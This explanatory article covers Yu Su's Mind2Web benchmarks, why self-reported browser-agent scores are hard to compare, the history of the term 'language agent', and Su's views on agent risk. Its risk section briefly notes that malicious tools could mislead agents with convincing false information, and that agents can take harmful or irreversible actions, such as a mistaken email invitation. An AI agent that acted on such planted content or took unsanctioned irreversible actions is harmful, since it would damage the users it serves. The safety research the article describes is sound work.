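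AI companies advertise their products with Online-Mind2Web scores, which is the clearest sign of the benchmark's adoption. Google reported 69.0% for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use in October 2025, and OpenAI reported 92.8% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller reported 97% for Browser Use, the company he runs. That is the highest score of 2026, and it was still the highest on Steel.dev's list of browser-agent results in July.

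### How far to trust the scores

Most of these results come from the developers themselves, who used different judges. Browser Use built its judge with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, while Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* notes that OpenAI used a different one based on screenshots, so the two companies' scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI's score of 92.8% does not correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300, so the company must have averaged several runs or used a different number of tasks.

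Several systems have two published scores. The table compares the main figure for each with one from another company.

| System | Main published score | Another company's figure |
|---|---|---|
| ABP with Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% | 86% |
| TinyFish | 90.0% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 65.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 61.3% | 44.3% |

The alternative figures for ABP and TinyFish come from Browser Use, a competitor. The other two, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card*, come from Browserbase, which worked with Google on the evaluation. So none of these testers was disinterested. Even so, scores for one company's agent differ by up to 17 points, which is more than the gap between most competing products.

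Online-Mind2Web can still distinguish a strong agent from a weak one, but it no longer reliably ranks the best. The top four scores on Steel.dev's list are within seven points of each other, a smaller gap than the nine points between TinyFish's two scores. High scores on Online-Mind2Web also do not show that agents have mastered the web. In July, the best score on it was 97.0%, but the best on Steel.dev's list for ClawBench, a newer test of everyday online tasks, was 33.3%.

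Scores on Mind2Web 2 leave more room for improvement. In Wizwand's May list, *Web Navigation on Mind2Web 2*, the 2026 scores range from 1.6% to 30.7%, with the highest from a system called Quest-35B. The list includes none of the leading companies' 2026 models, so it does not show how well the best current systems would do.

The OSU NLP Group has tried to address the problem of self-reported scores. It keeps separate Online-Mind2Web leaderboards for human and automatic judging, and has outsourced the human judging. Developers can also ask the organisers to check their results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025), for example, describes collecting three human verdicts per task and having the organisers validate the result. For Mind2Web 2, the group keeps the scoring scripts for 120 tasks private and scores submissions itself. This prevents developers from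 scoring their own agents, but the organisers are not entirely neutral either, because Su now runs NeoCognition, which builds agents.

Errors by judges are harder to remove. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) reviewed 150 results recorded as failures on five benchmarks for web, office and desktop tasks. In 10.7% of cases the agent had succeeded and the scoring method was wrong, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. An agent that scores 97% on Online-Mind2Web has failed only nine of its 300 tasks, so a few such errors could change the ranking of the top agents.

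Websites also keep changing. Xue and colleagues promised to replace broken tasks with others of similar difficulty. That keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from 2025 and 2026 may be based on slightly different tasks.

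## How the idea of a "language agent" spread

Other researchers run Mind2Web and publish their scores, so its spread is easy to trace. It is harder to trace how the idea of a "language agent" spread, because several people were promoting the term at the same time.

Su made his case in September 2023 in an essay called *Language agents*. Public interest in agents was intense, and Auto-GPT, an experimental agent program, had collected more than 145,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in four months. Su pointed out that agents are one of the oldest concepts in AI and a standard topic in introductory courses, and asked what was different this time.

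He proposed naming the new agents after language, "their most salient trait", because they use it to think as well as to communicate with people and each other. By reasoning in words, they can combine information from different sources and plan several steps ahead without a programmer laying out the procedure.

Su illustrated this change with a comparison to human evolution. Mice can learn a maze and pigs can learn a video game, but language lets people reason about things that have not happened and pass on what they know. In his view, earlier AI agents were like the other animals because they learned one fixed task through repeated training.

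In his 2024 slides, *A holistic and critical look at language agents*, Yu Su contrasted three generations of agents. The ratings in the slides are his own judgements, not measurements.

| | Logical agents | Neural agents | Language agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can express | Little: only what their formal logic allows | More: anything a fairly small network can encode | Almost anything, especially what people can put into words |
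| How they reason | By explicit, sound but rigid rules | Implicitly, with some randomness, and rigidly | Flexibly and partly in the open, but imprecisely |
| How well they adapt | Poorly: people must supply the knowledge | Moderately: they learn from data but need a lot of it | Well: they start with what the language model knows |

### Su's framework

The essay also describes the parts of a language agent. Su treats the model's weights as its main long-term memory, and the text it is currently processing as its working memory because the model both stores and reasons over that text. Others had treated an external database as long-term memory, but Su thought this captured only part of human memory, which is highly interconnected. HippoRAG, which links facts in a graph, later applied the same view.

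Tools give an agent current information, special abilities such as precise calculation, and ways to act. If someone asks how their average weekly sleep has changed over six months, an agent could fetch the records from a database, write a program to calculate the averages and draw a chart. Programmers used to connect such tools by hand. Su thought language agents were beginning to do this themselves, though he called them "still very unstable" at it.

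Su uses "grounding" in two senses. One is turning an instruction into a plan that has the intended effect in a particular environment, as Pangu and Mind2Web require. The other is keeping an agent's statements faithful to the information it has, so that a cited page supports the claim. An agent combines reasoning and planning, which AI researchers had usually studied separately, when it works out in words what is happening and then decides what to do.

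The most speculative part is Su's "textual twin world theory". In this theory, a model that has read enough about apples and related concepts, such as fruit and red, might understand what an apple is without seeing one, because the connections between the concepts would mirror those in the physical world. Su had once believed the opposite, and he still made an exception for skills such as riding a bike.

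### Is language what sets these agents apart?

Agents that work from screenshots call the name "language agent" into question. Su's own group moved from Mind2Web, which used HTML, to SeeAct-V, a 2024 version of SeeAct that sees only the screen and clicks on pixel positions. Su argued in his slides that language still does "the heavy lifting" in such agents, because they use it to reason and communicate.

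SeeAct-V fits that description because one model decides what to click and describes it in words, and UGround then finds the item on the screen. Most of the remaining errors came from planning, not from finding items, so the difficult decisions were still made in language. That is due to SeeAct-V's design, though, and an agent could in principle go straight from a screenshot to a click. The group's first web agent, MindAct, already fitted the definition poorly, since it read instructions in English but picked actions from a list without writing out any reasoning.

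Su claims only that language makes thinking much more powerful, and concedes that thought does not require it. Infants, for example, can reason about physical objects before they can speak. Wang later found another example in small networks, in experiments on implicit reasoning.

Even that is hard to test, because using language is difficult to separate from the knowledge a model gains by training on text. An agent that wrote nothing down would still have that knowledge. Su's slides attribute the agents' adaptability to both, and neither the slides nor the essay measures their effects separately.

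In a 2026 talk, *Intelligence + Continual Learning = Expertise*, Su attributed the advance more broadly to models that combine several senses in one representation, which also supports reasoning and communication. This explanation is easier to defend than the 2023 version, but it makes "language agent" a less obvious name.

### Who used the term first

Su did not coin the term "language agent". Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind used it in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) for systems that could only produce text. They contrasted these with "delegate agents", which take physical actions on a person's behalf, but noted that the distinction was not sharp, because someone could connect a language agent's output to a machine. Su's meaning is almost the reverse of theirs, since it requires the ability to act.

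Research at Princeton University, where Shunyu Yao was a doctoral student of Karthik Narasimhan, did much to shape the newer meaning. Yao's 2022 paper on WebShop, the simulated online shop, already has "grounded language agents" in its title. Yao also co-wrote *Reflexion* (2023), subtitled "Language Agents with Verbal Reinforcement Learning". Its method turns feedback on a failed attempt into written advice for the next one.

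In *Language Agents in the Digital World*, published on 24 July 2023, Yao and Narasimhan argued that the name "language models" undersold systems that could carry out digital tasks "using language as the primary medium". Su made a similar argument in his essay about two months later. He also made it in a talk at Fudan University, *What are language agents and why should we study them?*, on 11 August, probably in 2023. It is unclear who influenced whom, but in his essay Su thanks Yao, among many others, for discussions that helped shape his views.

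In the same month as Su's essay, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) published a competing framework, *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*. It describes any agent by its memory, the actions available to it and how it chooses among them. Actions can be external, such as clicking a button, or internal, such as retrieving a memory. The framework draws on older AI programs that repeatedly applied if-then rules. Its terms are more precisely defined than those in Su's essay, which makes it better for comparing two agents, but the essay covers more ground and discusses in more depth why language agents matter as a category.

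Sumers and colleagues cite four earlier works when they introduce language agents, including Yao and Narasimhan's post but nothing by Su. In the announcement of a 2024 talk, Georgia Tech's *IC Spring Seminar Series with Guest Speaker Shunyu Yao*, Yao says he "helped invent" language agents. Su promoted the term and organised a set of ideas around it.

### Talks, a tutorial and wider use

Su's most prominent effort was a tutorial at EMNLP, a major conference on natural language processing, in Miami on 15 November 2024. *Language Agents* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lasted three and a half hours and had four speakers. Su gave the introduction, and he and Yao, then at OpenAI, covered reasoning, memory and planning. Tao Yu of the University of Hong Kong covered applications and evaluation, and Diyi Yang of Stanford covered multi-agent systems, safety and social effects.

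The tutorial's description repeats Su's argument for the name almost word for word, so three researchers from other institutions backed the argument too, including Yao, who had been making a similar case. The organisers put the slides and a recording online.

In his 2024 slides, Su answered critics who saw agents as thin wrappers around language models. He describes an "LLM-first" view, in which building an agent mostly means writing prompts for a large language model (LLM) and adding software to it. He prefers an "agent-first" view, in which the old problems of perception, planning and reasoning remain, but language offers new ways to tackle them.

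Other researchers were already using the term "language agent". *Agents* (2023), an open-source framework, called language agents a promising step towards general AI. *Igniting Language Intelligence* (2023), a survey, compared them with reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards.

Philosophers also took up the term. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) both focus on the characters in a simulated town called Smallville. These characters record their observations and plans in ordinary language. *AI Wellbeing* uses "language agents" to mean systems built much like them, a narrower definition than Su's. The term therefore spread by several routes, and a writer who uses it did not necessarily get it from Su.

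### The term in 2026

Researchers still use the term "language agent". It appears in the titles of two 2026 papers, *SocialVeil* (February), on agents' social intelligence, and *Agent-Reflex* (October), on teaching agents to act reflectively. Princeton NLP also used it in a spring 2026 lecture. These examples do not show how common the term is compared with the alternatives.

Su's own company, NeoCognition, used "AI agents" rather than "language agents" throughout its launch announcement, and recent papers on its Hugging Face page have "LLM Agents" and "Deep Research Agents" in their titles. Su still said "language agents" in his 2026 talk. He had objected to "LLM agents" in 2024 because some other technology might later provide the language ability. The term "computer-use agent" describes what an agent operates rather than how it thinks, so a system can be both a computer-use agent and a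 language agent.

### What Su says about risk

Su's essay separates tools that only read from tools that change the world. He considers the risk from a calculator moderate because it can at worst mislead the agent, whereas an email tool can do immediate harm. In his example, an agent mishears "Sara" as "Satya" and invites the company's chief executive to a meeting.

The division is useful, but what an agent reads can affect what it does next. Su's group had found that language models readily accept information that contradicts what they learned in training if it is coherent and convincing. Su warned that malicious tools could exploit this.

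One safeguard is to ask the user before every action with side effects. The assistant that Semantic Machines built for Microsoft Outlook worked this way. But frequent requests "can quickly become a burden", and Su knew of no good general solution. He also listed irreversible actions among the new risks that agents bring. WebDreamer predicts the result of a click before making it, which offers some protection if the prediction is right.

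Su called the risks "very serious" and urged extreme caution before deployment. He was still "conservatively optimistic" that people would learn to control these agents, but he gave little reason why. He was blunter in his 2024 slides, where he described safety research as "far behind" development and deployment. Yao and Narasimhan had covered a wider range of dangers in July 2023, including deliberate misuse and a threat to human existence.

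Su has since received funding for safety work from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Its profile *Yu Su* describes a project with Sun and another researcher, Lin, to build a virtual environment for testing and defending computer-use agents in hostile, web-like settings. The OSU NLP Group does other research on agent security.

### The case for agents that specialise

In his 2026 talk, Su asked why agents are so good at coding and "so terrible at anything else". He argued that code suits them unusually well because the task, the errors and the test results are all in symbols they can read. Ordinary work takes place in millions of "micro-worlds". For example, two companies may set up the same software differently. In his view, no single fixed model can capture all these variations, so agents must learn on the job.

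Su defines intelligence as the ability to reason through an unfamiliar problem using the information available, and expertise as reliable, efficient performance in a particular field. An expert scheduling a meeting considers people's authority, their priorities and the urgency of the matter, as well as the free slots in their calendars. Continual learning would turn intelligence into expertise by compressing experience into a form the agent can reuse, such as new model weights, a graph of facts or a set of skills.

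Su illustrates this with a graph of expertise against intelligence. Continual learning makes expertise rise with intelligence, and a better learning method makes the line steeper. Without continual learning, a more powerful model is only "the world's smartest novice". He speculates that beyond some threshold an agent could keep gaining expertise without a stronger model. The graph is not based on data, and he acknowledges that researchers still need to work out how to measure expertise. The idea that today's models may already be good enough suits a start-up that cannot easily compete with the largest companies on model size.

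Su has also claimed that agents complete tasks as intended only about 50% of the time. The Next Web reported the claim in April 2026 and noted that NeoCognition had not backed it with a published benchmark. Walden Catalyst's *NeoCognition Emerges from Stealth to Build Expert AI Agents* repeated the figure without giving a source. Both pieces appeared as the company announced its funding round, when Su had a financial interest in presenting current agents as unreliable. The Next Web wrote that the figure broadly matched tests of coding agents, but Su says agents do best at coding.

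"Half the time" is also ambiguous. If an agent always succeeds at the same half of its tasks, users can learn which ones to give it. If it has an even chance on every task, it will complete five in a row only about 3% of the time (0.5^5 ≈ 0.03). Su's complaint that agents cannot work independently is much stronger in the second case, but an average success rate does not distinguish between the two.

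Current benchmarks do not support a single figure. An estimate of 50% falls between July's top scores on Online-Mind2Web (97.0%) and ClawBench (33.3%), but a different choice of tasks could make the estimate much higher or lower.
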